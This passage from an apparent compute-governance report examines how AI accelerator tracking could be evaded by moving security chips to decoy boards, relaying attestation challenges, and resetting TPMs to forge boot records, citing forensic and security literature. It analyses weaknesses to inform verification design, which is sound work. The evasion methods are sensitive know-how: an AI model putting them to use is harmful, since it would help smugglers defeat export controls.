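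A TPM's maker likewise normally loads the endorsement key and its certificate at the factory, before a computer manufacturer solders the TPM to a board. Any chip that receives its identity before it is soldered has to tolerate some heat.

### How many times can the solder melt?

Engineers call each melting of the solder a reflow cycle. The usual industry test for a new package puts samples through three cycles. Mounting a chip at the factory takes one or two, and a transplant can add three more: to remove the chip, attach new solder balls and remount it. A transplanted chip may therefore have been through more reflow cycles than its maker tested for.

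Exceeding the tested number of cycles doesn't mean the chip will fail. Dennehy, in *Reliability of Ball Grid Arrays Converted from Pb-free to Tin-Lead*, acknowledges that manufacturers worry about the extra cycles from replacing solder balls, but cites evidence that BGAs are generally very robust. Dennehy works for a company that replaces solder balls commercially, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the forensic results described later also support it.

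The joints are more fragile than the chip. Pecht and colleagues (2010) at the University of Maryland reworked BGA assemblies once or three times, then cycled them between −55 °C and 125 °C until joints failed. With lead-free solder, one rework led to an 18% reduction in the number of cycles it took for 0.1% of the assemblies to fail. Three reworks reduced that number by roughly 100%, so the weakest assemblies would fail almost at once.

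This result is a limited problem for a smuggler, because the 0.1% mark describes the weakest joints rather than typical ones, and a decoy in an air-conditioned room would undergo much smaller temperature swings. A successful transplant also needs only one removal and one remounting. The result matters more for botched attempts, because every correction adds heat. Heckmann's procedure calls for removing the chip again whenever an X-ray shows a bad contact, and by the third try the joints might be nearly useless.

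### Underfill

Some manufacturers fill the gap between a chip and its board with an epoxy glue called underfill. The glue spreads stress over the whole underside of the chip, so the solder balls bear less of it when someone drops the device or when the chip and board expand at different rates. Phone makers use a lot of underfill. In the iPhone 7, according to Heckmann, it joins the memory chip to the board and to the small components around it.

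Underfill makes removal much riskier because melting the solder no longer frees the chip. The technician has to apply more heat or cut the glue, and either can damage the chip or tear copper tracks off the board. Hardened glue then remains on both the chip and the board. Ence and colleagues describe examiners who use strong chemicals on it and scrape off the rest, which can also ruin the chip.

But underfill does not prevent a transplant. In Heckmann's main demonstration, on an encrypted BlackBerry, both of the chips he needed had underfill beneath them, and he moved both successfully. Ence and colleagues used the type of memory chip as a rough indication of whether it had been glued, and found no statistically significant difference in removal temperature between the types.

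It does not appear to be public whether any accelerator maker puts underfill beneath its external root of trust. Servers rarely get dropped, so there is less reason to glue down a small chip in a server than in a phone. Underfill would be a cheap way to discourage transplants because more chips would be lost in the attempt, but a tamper-responding enclosure would be a much stronger obstacle.

### Transplants in forensic laboratories

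The best evidence about complete transplants comes from police work on damaged phones. Investigators could once remove a phone's memory chip and read it directly. Modern phones encrypt the memory with a key that never leaves another chip, so when a phone is too damaged to repair, investigators have to move the whole set of chips to a working phone of the same model, called the donor.

The BlackBerry 9900's processor contained a hardware key that Heckmann could not read, and the phone's memory contained the encrypted data. He removed both chips and soldered them onto a donor board in place of the corresponding chips. The phone started normally. This is a close physical parallel to an accelerator transplant, since the key kept working on a different board without anyone extracting it. However, the demonstration used a single phone and gives no success rate.

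The processor was also harder to move than a root-of-trust controller. It was a "package on package", in which one packaged chip is soldered on top of another. Heckmann, Markantonakis and colleagues (2018) say in *Forensic smartphone analysis using adhesives* that ordinary transplant methods destroy such stacks, and they contributed a way to keep the two layers aligned. Microchip's controller is a single package, so it doesn't have this problem.

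*Forensic recovery via chip-transplantation in samsung smartphones* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment, in which a team from Sungkyunkwan University and the Korean National Police Agency moved a dedicated security chip between two Samsung phones of the same model. The chip, an embedded secure element with only six contacts, helps check the user's screen lock and protect encryption keys. The team set the same unlock pattern on both phones, then replaced the first phone's secure element with the one from the second.

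The phone's logs showed normal communication with the transplanted chip, but the phone would not unlock with the correct pattern. The team concluded that recovering the data requires moving the processor, flash memory and secure element together. The solder joints had presented little difficulty, but the phone stayed locked because the secure element was linked to information elsewhere in the phone. A decoy board has no user data to unlock, so its owner would only need the chip to power up, communicate and sign.

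Song and colleagues also found that a Samsung phone with an unlock pattern set still started and displayed its lock screen when its secure element was missing, but nobody could unlock it. A Google Pixel 3 did not start at all when they simulated damage to its equivalent chip, the Titan M. An accelerator without its external root of trust might behave like either phone.

*A study on the recovery of damaged iPhone* (2025) calls chip transplantation a last resort and says that the miniaturisation of the main processor makes success hard to guarantee. Commercial firms still offer it. Payam Data Recovery, an Australian company, says it moved four critical components from a badly damaged Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra to an identical phone bought for the purpose. This claim comes from the company's own advertising, but it suggests that the skill has spread beyond government laboratories.

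Forensic work is harder than the smuggler's task in some respects. The original phone may have been burned, bent or submerged, and the investigator gets only one attempt to recover evidence that might matter in court. A smuggler would start with an undamaged board and could practise on scrap boards.

### A measured success rate

Ence and colleagues provide the most useful number, although it covers only part of a transplant. They analysed 259 chip removals performed at a university crime laboratory in Utah between May 2016 and February 2018. The laboratory received phones from police forces across the United States, removed the memory chips with heat and tried to read them. It failed 14 times, a success rate of about 95%. With a sample this size, the true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

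Temperature did not explain the failures. The average removal temperatures for the successful and unsuccessful chips differed by only 0.03 °C. Something else must have been responsible, perhaps damage that was there before the phone arrived, or mistakes in cleaning and handling.

Memory chips like these have between 40 and 225 solder points, so Microchip's 84-ball controller is well within that range. But the examiners read the chips in adapters and did not solder them to new boards, so the 95% leaves out the risks of remounting. However, the smuggler chooses the decoy board's design and could perhaps hold the chip in a socket too, which would make remounting matter less.

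The figure also doesn't measure damage to the boards left behind. The laboratory treated the phones as expendable, but a smuggler wants to sell or use the accelerator. If the security chip and the accelerator board each have an independent 0.95 probability of surviving, the probability that both survive is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. No published measurement gives the probability that an accelerator board survives the chip's removal.

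### The iPhone 13 screen

Small workshops have done comparable work with much less at stake. In November 2021, the repair company iFixit reported that replacing the screen of an iPhone 13 disabled Face ID, Apple's facial recognition system, even if the replacement came from another new iPhone 13. Each phone was paired with a small microcontroller on its original screen. Apple's authorised technicians could use the company's software to pair a new screen, but independent shops had no access to that software.

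Some of them moved the chip instead. They unsoldered the microcontroller from the broken screen and soldered it to the replacement. The phone accepted the new screen because it still detected the old chip, which it used to identify the screen. One experienced shop had been swapping screen chips since the iPhone X, for other reasons, and had reduced the job to about 15 minutes. It was also stocking up on replacement screens with the chip position already empty. Another technician thought some shops could do the job in 30 minutes.

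Most repair shops couldn't do it. The same technician estimated that three in ten did any soldering and one in ten could handle BGA work. The equipment cost thousands of dollars and took a lot of practice to use. An iFixit engineer destroyed two screens trying to remove the chip for photographs.

Apple soon made the swap unnecessary for Face ID. According to an iFixit guide by Smith, the feature survives a screen replacement on any iPhone 13 running iOS 15.2 or newer. The episode is still good evidence of how available the skill is. The world has tens of thousands of phone repair shops, so even if the estimate of one shop in ten is several times too high, a smuggler would have plenty of people to hire. However, iFixit's account comes from interviews, not a survey, and a screen is simpler to work on than an accelerator board.

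### What the losses would cost

Suppose an owner wants to move six security chips from one board, and each move succeeds with probability 0.95. If the moves are independent, the probability that all six chips survive is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so the owner would lose at least one identity about a quarter of the time. The result depends heavily on the success rate for a single chip:

| Success rate per chip | Probability that all six survive | Chips lost per 1,000 moved |
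|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 10 |

Treating the moves as independent is only an approximation. A badly adjusted machine could ruin all six chips, and heat meant for one chip might damage the next. On the other hand, the later moves should go better than the early ones because of practice.

Destroying a chip normally destroys its identity for good, because the key exists nowhere else and the owner cannot make another. The identity may be recoverable if only the package has failed and the silicon is intact. Heckmann repaired a broken wire inside a memory chip's package and then read the memory, and the thesis *Hardware security assessment through repair of damaged device* investigates moving intact silicon from a faulty package to a working one. This laboratory work is slow, so few smugglers would want to repeat it for fifty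 chips.

How much a lost identity matters depends on the verifier. If it checks each accelerator separately, an owner who saves five identities out of six can still hide five accelerators, but must explain why the sixth stopped responding. Accelerators break down, so a few unresponsive ones would not prove anything, but an inspector could ask to see the broken hardware. Fifty failures in a thousand, all within a few weeks of delivery, would be much harder to explain. A smuggler's failed chip transfers are more useful to a tracking scheme if it treats every unresponsive chip as a reason to visit.

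Labour is unlikely to stop anyone. At 15 minutes each, a thousand chips would take one technician 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. An accelerator board is harder to take apart and more expensive to ruin, but even if each chip took four hours, the total would be 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person. The wages of a few good technicians would have been small compared with the value of the servers allegedly diverted in the New York case.

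## What a moved chip still proves on another board

A security chip that still works after being moved to a decoy board must produce responses that a verifier will accept. Part of each response comes from inside the chip and moves with it, but the rest came from the original board, so the decoy board has to supply that part.

### What the decoy must supply

A plain secure element needs the least from a decoy board. It signs any challenge it receives, so the decoy only has to provide power, a compatible connection and software to relay messages. Its answer would be the same as on the original board, because the answer never included information about that board.

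A TPM's endorsement key and certificate are also inside the chip, as are the attestation keys it uses for most signatures. The certificates for those attestation keys depend on the endorsement key. If a verifier sends a random number and asks only for a signature, a moved TPM responds as it did before.

The boot record doesn't move in the same way. The PCRs go back to their starting values when the TPM loses power, and the new host then fills them again. To reproduce the old values, the host has to send the same hashes in the same order. A second server of the same model would do this simply by starting up, provided that it had the same firmware, settings and operating system. A different firmware version would change at least one register. (A dishonest host might also reset the TPM and send it false hashes, which is a separate weakness.)

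An eRoT moved to another board keeps its key, certificate and firmware. The key is derived only from the eRoT's own silicon and firmware, so a new board doesn't change it. The flash memory that the eRoT guards is a separate chip, so the eRoT would report the same hash as before if the decoy's flash held the same firmware image. An empty flash or a different release would give a different hash.

Some eRoT measurements, such as serial numbers, are specific to the individual unit. In its guide for the GB200 switch tray, Nvidia leaves these out of the reference values it publishes and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. The guide doesn't specify which component's serial number it means. If it's the board's or the neighbouring chip's, it might change after a transplant, and a verifier could notice by comparing the value with its own records instead of ignoring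 it.

It's also unclear what an eRoT would do if the processor it guards never started. It might keep signing reports, or it might record a fault and stop. The decoy would be much harder to build if the eRoT required particular signals from a working GPU.

The standards are based on the assumption that the key stays in its device. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), from the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, compares a device's identity certificate to the serial-number plate on its case. When a device presents the certificate and signs a challenge, management software is supposed to accept this as proof of the device's identity. The proof is valid only if nobody can copy the key and the key is permanently present in the device. A good security chip prevents copying, but the key stays in the device only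 because solder or a connector holds the chip to the board.

### The cuckoo attack

A valid signature doesn't show which machine the signing chip is in. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Bryan Parno describes a user, Alice, who wants to check her computer before typing a secret into it. She requests an attestation from its TPM, but malware on the computer forwards her request to a TPM in a machine that the attacker owns. The attacker's TPM is genuine, so it returns a valid signature and certificate, along with a record of good software, and Alice concludes that her computer is safe. Parno calls this a cuckoo attack because the attacker substitutes his own TPM for Alice's, as a cuckoo replaces another bird's egg with its own.

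The certificate can't help Alice, because it shows only that the key belongs to *some* TPM. Parno expresses the problem in formal logic. In his notation, On(t, c) means that TPM t is in computer c, and Alice in effect relies on this rule:

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

In words, the rule is that if the computer reports that a TPM is inside it, the TPM is inside it. Alice knows that nobody has tampered with her computer, so she infers that the TPM is safe and that the computer is trustworthy. But the TPM is really in the attacker's machine, which isn't physically secure, so the same set of rules also implies that her computer is *not* trustworthy. Parno traces the contradiction to the rule about the computer's report, since an infected computer can report whatever it likes.

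He suggests two replacements for the rule. One is a hardwired channel that lets the user connect directly to the TPM in the machine. The other relies on a trusted person's word:

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

For an AI server, that person could be the manufacturer, whose factory records show which TPM went into which machine. *SGXIO* (2017), a design for protecting input and output on Intel processors, uses a similar defence by requiring the checking software to know the right TPM's key in advance.

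This works against a cuckoo attack, where the attacker's TPM has the wrong key, but not against a transplant, where the moved TPM has the right one. Parno's second formula doesn't include a date, so the manufacturer's statement still satisfies it after someone has removed the TPM. The hardwired channel fails too, because an inspector who plugged a cable straight into the decoy's TPM would reach the registered TPM.

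*Presence Attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "existence", whether a genuine security component answered, from "residence", whether that component is in the device the user is holding. A chip transplanted into a decoy passes both tests, because the chip is genuine and the decoy is the device the user is holding.

De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, define a secure test as one that almost never accepts a key unless the root of trust inside the chosen device issued it. They point out that even an uncompromised root of trust cannot determine which device it is in. They therefore use a fingerprint as the challenge. A person touches a sensor on the verifier and then one on the device, and only a root of trust wired to the second sensor can read the same finger. On a decoy with a suitable sensor, this test would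 correctly show that the chip was in the decoy. The owner is lying about the compute die rather than the chip's location, and none of these tests checks the compute die.

### Evidence from two machines

In confidential computing, a processor protects a customer's program from whoever runs the server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) observes that the processor's attestation certifies what code is running but not where. It describes a "mix-and-match" attack, in which the attacker runs the protected program on a machine he controls, gets a genuine report from its processor, and presents it with a genuine TPM signature from a different server in a reputable data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a similar attack that pairs a real report from one machine with an organisation's certificates for another.

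Rezabek and colleagues' defence makes the two pieces of evidence refer to each other. The processor and the TPM both record parts of the start-up process, so the verifier can check that the records agree. Matching records aren't enough on their own, because machines with the same software produce many of the same values. The researchers note that PCR 0 in particular isn't distinctive enough. In the stronger version, the processor's signed report includes a hash of a second key belonging to a software TPM that runs on the server. The physical TPM releases that key only if the server started with approved software.

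This kind of link could be useful for accelerators, because a GPU's own signed report could refer to the security chip beside it. But Rezabek and colleagues assume nobody tampers with the hardware, and they explicitly rule out chip extraction. They trust the data-centre operator not to attempt it because its reputation is worth more than anything it could gain, but in a smuggling case the operator may be the smuggler.

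The rest of this literature makes similar exclusions. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave hardware attacks out of scope, as do Zhang and colleagues, and *TEE Anchor* doesn't consider attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. These exclusions are reasonable when the threat is malware, but they mean that a security proof in these papers doesn't cover an owner who physically modifies the hardware.

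### Can timing show that two chips are close together?

A tracking scheme might want to measure two distances, from the verifier to the security chip and from the security chip to the compute die. A transplant doesn't change the first distance because the chip is still at the approved address, so only the second could reveal the transplant.

Most research has been about the first. Parno considered distance bounding, which uses response time to put an upper limit on how far away a device is, as a ping does. But TPMs at the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to go around the Earth about four times. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues add that newer hardware is faster but its timing is still too irregular, because light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond and distance-bounding protocols tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. They also note that proximity doesn't identify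 a device if several are in range, as they would be in a data centre.

Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) were more optimistic in *Catching the Cuckoo*. They considered an attacker who steals a public kiosk, replaces it with an imitation, and forwards every challenge to the stolen machine. Unlike Parno's Alice, the user already knows the real TPM's key, so this is close to a transplant in reverse, where the key has been taken away and the decoy has to contact it remotely.

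Their method relies on repetition. A smart card sends the kiosk a long series of challenges and compares the total time with times recorded earlier under clean conditions. They tested a TPM in a Dell desktop computer with runs of 200 challenges, each run taking about 149 seconds. Within the largest group of similar runs, the times varied so little that the researchers put the detectable delay at about 0.8 milliseconds, with 95% confidence. The attacker would have to carry 1.5 megabytes of messages within that margin:

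1.5 megabytes × 8 bits ÷ 0.00082 s ≈ 14.6 gigabits per second

(The paper gives 14.8, presumably from less rounded figures.) The speed of light would set an even tighter limit. The 0.8 milliseconds, spread over 200 challenges, allow about 4 microseconds each, so the stolen kiosk could be no more than about 600 metres away.

But the experiment doesn't support a limit that precise. The researchers timed the TPM and the smart card separately and never ran the whole system. The TPM's times fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, about five times the margin. The smart card's times split almost evenly between 1.4 and 2.0 seconds, a gap more than 700 times the margin. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are likely. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would correctly report a transplanted TPM as nearby.

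*simTPM* (2019) puts a TPM on a phone's SIM card, which can be moved to another phone. The card has to check that the code measuring the phone's start-up is running nearby, so it times the first measurement. One threshold the researchers consider is 721 microseconds. Light could travel about 108 km and back in that time, so the threshold could detect a relay between countries but not necessarily one across a city.

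Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018), in *ProximiTEE*, use a small trusted device that plugs into a server, for example by USB. Puddu explains the protocol in his doctoral thesis:

1. The device checks the attestation of a protected program on the server's processor and sets up an encrypted connection to it.
2. The device sends a random number r, and the program returns r + 1.
3. They repeat this n times, and the device counts how many answers arrive within a set time.
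4. If a large enough share are fast, the device tells the remote verifier that the processor is nearby.

The device keeps checking afterwards and stops passing data to the program if an answer is suspiciously late. Unplugging the device revokes the server's approval. The researchers describe their work as the first experimental demonstration that such a check can be secure and reliable for processors of this type.

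This is much closer to what a tracking scheme needs. A security chip could challenge the GPU beside it and sign for a remote verifier only if the GPU answered quickly. But any processor can add one to a number, so the test identifies the right processor only because the encrypted connection depends on a key that the processor's own attestation authenticates. If the GPU has no key of its own, someone could replace it with a cheap processor on the decoy. If it does have a key, a verifier could query it directly and might not need the security chip.

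The device is also designed to be portable. In one of Puddu's examples, an organisation upgrades its computer by unplugging the device and attaching it to a new computer, which takes over the old one's role. That is convenient for an honest organisation, but an export official wants an identity that can't move between machines. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also object that the scheme depends on a trusted device remaining intact in an untrusted place. Security chips on accelerator boards face the same difficulty.

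*PRA-TLS* (2026) replaces timing with a shared secret. Two protected programs on one machine can derive the same key from its hardware. One encrypts the verifier's random number, and the other has to decrypt it. If the evidence came from a different machine, the keys don't match and decryption fails. This avoids noisy clocks, but it relies on both programs drawing on the same machine's secrets, so a separate security chip would first need some form of pairing with the compute die.

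### What happens when a PC gets a new motherboard

Repair technicians often see the effects of a separate identity chip. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, usually relies on the TPM to release the key that unlocks the drive. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists events that make BitLocker ask for a recovery key instead, including fitting a new motherboard with a new TPM, moving the drive to another computer, and changing the PCR values that BitLocker checks.

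In *BitLocker Prompting for Recovery Key after Motherboard Replacement*, Dell tells customers that the prompt is normal and that they should enter their 48-digit key. The user may have the same drive, screen and case as before, but the TPM that could unlock the drive was removed with the old board.

A motherboard swap is imperfect evidence, because it changes several things at once. On most laptops, the processor is soldered to the motherboard and leaves with it. A better comparison comes from Supermicro, which warns customers about replacing only the TPM module on a server board. If they had encrypted the drives, the server won't start without the recovery key, even though the processor, board and drives are all the same. Microsoft's list also includes hiding the TPM from the operating system, in which case no hardware has moved at all. The drive's access depends on the TPM and not on the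 processor. (Some PCs have a TPM built into the processor, and there the identity would move with the processor, as it does with a key in a GPU.)

These cases show what a computer loses when its TPM is removed, but they don't show that the TPM would detect that it had been moved. If someone moved the old TPM and the encrypted drive to an identical computer that produced the same PCR values, nothing obvious would stop the TPM from releasing the key, though extra checks by the manufacturer could.

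When a company laptop's motherboard is reused, its identity can turn up in the wrong machine. Windows Autopilot is a Microsoft service that recognises a company's computers over the internet and sets them up automatically. Dell's *Deregister Microsoft Autopilot Before Repairing the Motherboard or Replacing the System* warns that the registration follows the motherboard unless the company cancels it. *Steps / Guides before repair for device registered with Windows Autopilot*, from the computer maker Getac, describes a customer's repaired laptop demanding a login from a company they have nothing to do with, because the replacement board used to belong to that company. Getac calls this fairly widespread.

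The original laptop has the opposite problem. A member of Microsoft's external staff explains in *Autopilot Motherboard Replacement Procedure* (2023) that Autopilot no longer recognises a laptop after its motherboard is replaced, and someone has to upload a new hardware hash. The hash contains various details about the device, so the whole board's identity moves, not just the TPM's. Still, ordinary repairs have led an online service to mistake one computer for another without any attempt at deception.

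### A registered server with eight GPUs

Suppose an owner registers a server like the DGX H100, with eight GPUs, at an address in Kuala Lumpur. The owner then moves the server's TPM and eRoTs to a decoy there and sends the GPUs to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Assume the GPUs still run without those chips, though nobody has demonstrated this. A verifier would learn different things depending on what it requests.

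A verifier might first ask the TPM to sign a random number. If the signature is valid, the certificate matches the registration, and the answer comes from the right city, the verifier knows that the TPM is working and that something can reach it. The answer would be the same whether the server held eight GPUs, seven, or none. The owner of a DGX H100 might be able to pass this test without moving the TPM, by removing the GPU tray and leaving the TPM on the motherboard tray, as long as the server still started.

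A signed boot record is harder to reproduce on a decoy machine. An ordinary office server has different firmware, so its PCR values will be wrong, but another machine of the same model will produce most or all of the right values. The record could still reveal that GPUs are missing, because some servers' firmware records the start-up code it loads from plug-in devices. The verifier would have to know which values to expect with all eight GPUs installed.

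The verifier could also ask for the eRoTs' reports. The eRoT for the GPU tray would sign a hash of the firmware in the flash beside it. If the decoy has a copy of that firmware, the report will look normal, but the firmware's presence in flash doesn't show that any GPU is running it.

The third option is to ask all eight GPUs to sign fresh challenges with their own keys and check the signatures against a list of the eight registered keys. The decoy can't produce these signatures. Getting only seven valid signatures would show that one GPU was missing or broken, which TPM signatures couldn't show, however many were collected.

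Even eight valid answers don't place the GPUs in Kuala Lumpur, however. The owner could forward the challenges to Shenzhen and send back the signatures, which would be a cuckoo attack with GPUs in place of TPMs. The signatures would show that all eight GPUs exist, have power and are in contact with someone at the registered address. To learn where they are, the verifier has to time them. The trip to Shenzhen and back adds at least

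2 × 2,500 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 17 milliseconds

and about 25 milliseconds over a direct fibre link. If the verifier knows the shortest time in which an H100 can sign, it can subtract that time and see whether the remainder is too short for a detour to Shenzhen. This works only if genuine GPUs in Kuala Lumpur regularly answer within the limit. If their signing times vary by 50 milliseconds, many honest answers will look as though they could have come from China.

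The verifier must also time the GPUs' signatures themselves, even if the GPUs' reports take a while to prepare. If it timed only the security chip's reply and collected the reports later, the mix-and-match problem would return. The timed reply could come from Kuala Lumpur and the untimed reports from Shenzhen, and all of them would be genuine.

The third option isn't available for a server full of Ampere cards because their GPUs can't attest for themselves. The verifier would have to rely on the CEC1712s instead, on cards that have them.

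## Resetting a TPM while its host keeps running

A TPM's boot record should cover everything since the computer last started. This works only if the TPM restarts when the computer restarts, and at no other time. If someone restarts the TPM alone, its registers return to their starting values while the computer keeps running, and software already on the machine can fill them with a false history.

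An owner who had removed GPUs from a server could use a false history to hide their absence, if the boot record would otherwise reveal it. The server could keep presenting the record it produced before the GPUs were removed.

*OSLO* (Kauer, 2007) lists three conditions for trusting a chain of hashes. The first code to run must be trustworthy and impossible to replace. Every later piece of code must be recorded before it runs. The TPM's registers must never return to their starting values unless trusted code takes control at the same moment. Resetting only the TPM breaks the third condition.

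### How a restart permits a false record

Suppose F is the hash of a server's firmware, S is the hash of its approved operating system, and X is the hash of an altered one. The verifier expects the register to contain c = H(H(0 ‖ F) ‖ S). The owner starts the altered system and then restarts only the TPM:

| Event | Value in the register |
|---|---|
| The server and TPM start together | 0 |
| The firmware enters the record | a = H(0 ‖ F) |
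| The altered system enters the record | b = H(a ‖ X) |
| The TPM restarts alone | 0 |
| The altered system sends F | a = H(0 ‖ F) |
| The altered system sends S | c = H(a ‖ S) |

Without the restart, the owner would have to find some m for which H(b ‖ m) = c to get from b to c. With a hash function like SHA-256, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, which is infeasible. The restart makes the search unnecessary, even though the hash function is no weaker and the TPM has computed every value correctly.

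The hashes F and S aren't secret either. A computer keeps a log of its measurements, because a verifier usually needs the individual entries to interpret the final value. The blog post *tpm attack*, by birb007 (2024), adds that many computers ship already configured, so the logs of two identical models often match unless their software or firmware versions differ.

When the verifier sends its challenge, the TPM signs c with its genuine key. The signature is valid and the challenge is fresh, but the record describes a system that isn't running. The attack forges the boot record without stealing the TPM's identity, because the private key never leaves the chip.

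### Kauer's resets in 2004 and 2007

Kauer, then at the Technische Universität Dresden, first found the problem in July 2004. One manufacturer's version 1.1 TPM had a maintenance setting that let software restart the chip without restarting the host. The discovery had little practical effect, since no product then used those chips for attestation.

Other TPMs lacked the setting, so Kauer tried a simple hardware attack on several TPMs on small plug-in boards. The attack required physical access to the chip's reset connection. The TPMs restarted while the computer kept running, and all their registers returned to their default values. Kauer doesn't give the version of these TPMs, and later papers disagree about whether it was 1.1 or 1.2. He presumed the attack would work on any TPM, but acknowledged that the Trusted Computing Group had never claimed to protect against hardware attacks. According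 to birb007, researchers at Dartmouth College published a similar attack the same year.

Other researchers had proposed a counter inside the TPM so that a verifier could detect reboots. Kauer explains that this wouldn't help, because an attacker could hold the TPM in reset while the computer started and release it later. The TPM would count one start, the correct number, but it would not have recorded the beginning of the boot.

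Kauer's own remedy relies on an instruction, available on some processors, that can launch a small trusted program at any time and record the program's hash in the TPM register PCR 17. An ordinary reset sets this register to −1, and only the instruction sets it to 0, so software can't produce the right value by restarting the TPM. But the TPM recognises the instruction by signals on the bus, and Kauer cites earlier work suggesting that an attacker with access to the bus could imitate them. The remedy is therefore useful against malware but much less useful against an owner with the equipment to tamper with the bus.

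### Resets by software alone

An attacker who has to open every machine can't attack many of them. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker who controlled the operating system could sometimes reset the TPM through software, without touching the hardware.

Their attack used sleep mode, in which the computer cuts power to most of its components, including the TPM. Normally the operating system tells the TPM to save its registers before sleep, and the firmware has the TPM restore them on waking. The researchers looked at what happened if the operating system skipped the save. Under the older TPM 1.2 standard, a TPM with nothing to restore becomes unusable until the whole computer restarts. TPM 2.0 lets it start afresh and calls for "corrective action" by the firmware, without specifying what that should be.

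They tested 11 configurations of PCs and mainboards:

- All six with TPM 2.0 allowed the reset. On one of these, a Gigabyte board, the false history didn't match the normal one, because the board's log listed measurements that its firmware had never sent to the TPM.
- None of the five with TPM 1.2 allowed it. Four disabled the TPM until the next restart, and the fifth kept its register values through sleep.

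TPM 2.0 was therefore weaker than TPM 1.2 on this point. One Dell desktop with the same main firmware in both tests was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 and safe with a TPM 1.2. Han and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and Asus, and recommended that TPM 2.0 copy TPM 1.2's behaviour.

A few Google Chromebook models from Acer, Lenovo and Poin2 had a different fault. The Chromium Projects' *Privilege escalation via unchecked TPM reset* explains that the main processor could restart the TPM through the power-management circuitry without restarting itself. According to the notice, resetting the TPM must also reset the main processor. Remote parties could no longer trust these laptops' reports of how they had booted, but the secrets inside the TPM were safe. A firmware update blocked software from reaching the faulty controls, and newly made laptops also got a different reset circuit.

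By 2024, some newer machines had a partial defence against the sleep attack. When birb007 tried it on a PC with a 13th-generation Intel processor, seven registers contained unfamiliar values instead of zeros after the PC woke. A separate TPM used with AMD processors behaved the same way. The start-up firmware probably detected that the TPM had lost power without saving its state, and deliberately invalidated the record. PCR 0 and several other registers were still blank. The defence also needs the firmware to run after the reset, which happens when a computer wakes but not when someone resets the TPM while the computer is awake.

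### A reset line under software control

*TPM GPIO fail* (June 2024) described a way to restart a separate TPM on Intel PCs without using sleep mode or touching the hardware. Hardware is supposed to control the reset line, the wire that restarts the TPM, but Intel's chipset lets software take control of it unless the start-up firmware locks the setting. An attacker who controlled the operating system could use this to restart the TPM and give it a new boot history.

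The lock would stop this, but the author had not found a single device that used it correctly. The post doesn't list the machines examined, so it is hard to generalise from this result. A developer's review of the code for locking such pins in coreboot, an open-source firmware project, partly supports it. One of the two basic locking functions needed each hardware platform to supply a list of pins, and none did.

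Intel said the fault wasn't in its products, because its confidential guide for firmware writers covered the lock. It didn't assign the flaw an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, but said it would remind the affected manufacturers of the guidance.

The lock does nothing if the start-up firmware is malicious, because that firmware runs before anything is locked. Intel declined to address this version of the attack, arguing that once someone has physical access, "the discrete TPM is an attack surface anyway", since they can put a device between the TPM and its connector and control what the TPM records. *TPM GPIO fail* concedes that this is strictly correct, and adds that a direct hardware reset is even easier. Intel's argument is relevant to tracking because an accelerator's owner always has physical access.

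Software resets could still be useful to an owner because they take almost no effort to repeat. If a server model has an unlocked reset line, one program could falsify the boot records of a thousand servers without anyone opening a case. A firmware update would prevent the software resets but not the hardware attack.

### The 2025 tests

Werling, Zahin and Seifert tested whether Kauer's hardware attack still worked 18 years later, using two machines with separate Infineon TPM 2.0 chips. They presented their results in *Not Discrete Enough* at the Cyber Security Experimentation and Test workshop in December 2025.

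One was a desktop computer with an ASRock B850 board, whose TPM was on a plug-in module. The other was a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop with a built-in TPM. The laptop had no convenient connector for the TPM, but the researchers could restart the chip after removing only the bottom cover. Both TPMs restarted while their hosts kept running.

The team then gave each TPM the history of a normal Windows start, and it released the key to the BitLocker-encrypted disk. The whole attack took about 10 minutes and cost much less than eavesdropping on the bus. It gives no way to extract the TPM's own identity key.

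Some machines are harder to attack. A hardware reset worked when birb007 tried it on a Dell desktop, but on an AMD board it also restarted the processor, which shared the reset signal. The design should behave this way, but the protection depends only on wiring, and birb007 notes that someone willing to modify the board could get around it. Having to modify the board would slow the owner down and put some hardware at risk, much as having to unsolder the chip does in a transplant.

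Werling and colleagues consider a TPM built into the processor a strong countermeasure, because nobody outside can reset it separately. They also recommend requiring a PIN as well as the TPM, which makes sense for a stolen laptop but not for a smuggled accelerator, whose owner would know the PIN. They rate bus encryption lowest, because it does not stop an attacker from obtaining and replaying the event log. Hiding the register values would work, but it would break the TPM standard, since attestation depends on reporting them.

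### Why a separate chip can't check its host

A TPM receives hashes over a few wires rather than inspecting the computer itself, and a signal on another wire resets it. The abstract of *Practical PCR forgery*, a 2024 talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference, says that extracting a TPM's main keys is rather difficult, but that an attacker can falsify its information about the system because the chip is outside the processor. The chip's tamper resistance protects only what is inside its package, and the owner controls the wires outside it.

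The owner might not need a reset attack on a decoy board, because the TPM starts with an empty record there. A second server of the same model would refill the record by booting normally. These attacks suggest that a much cheaper computer could refill it with false hashes, provided that its own firmware didn't write to the registers first or the owner could clear them afterwards.

All these results come from PCs, Chromebooks and PC mainboards, so they show what the TPM standard permits but not whether any particular AI server allows such a reset. The TPM in a DGX H100 is a plug-in module, like the one on the ASRock board, so its connections are probably easy to reach. But the server's reset wiring may differ, and nobody appears to have published a test.

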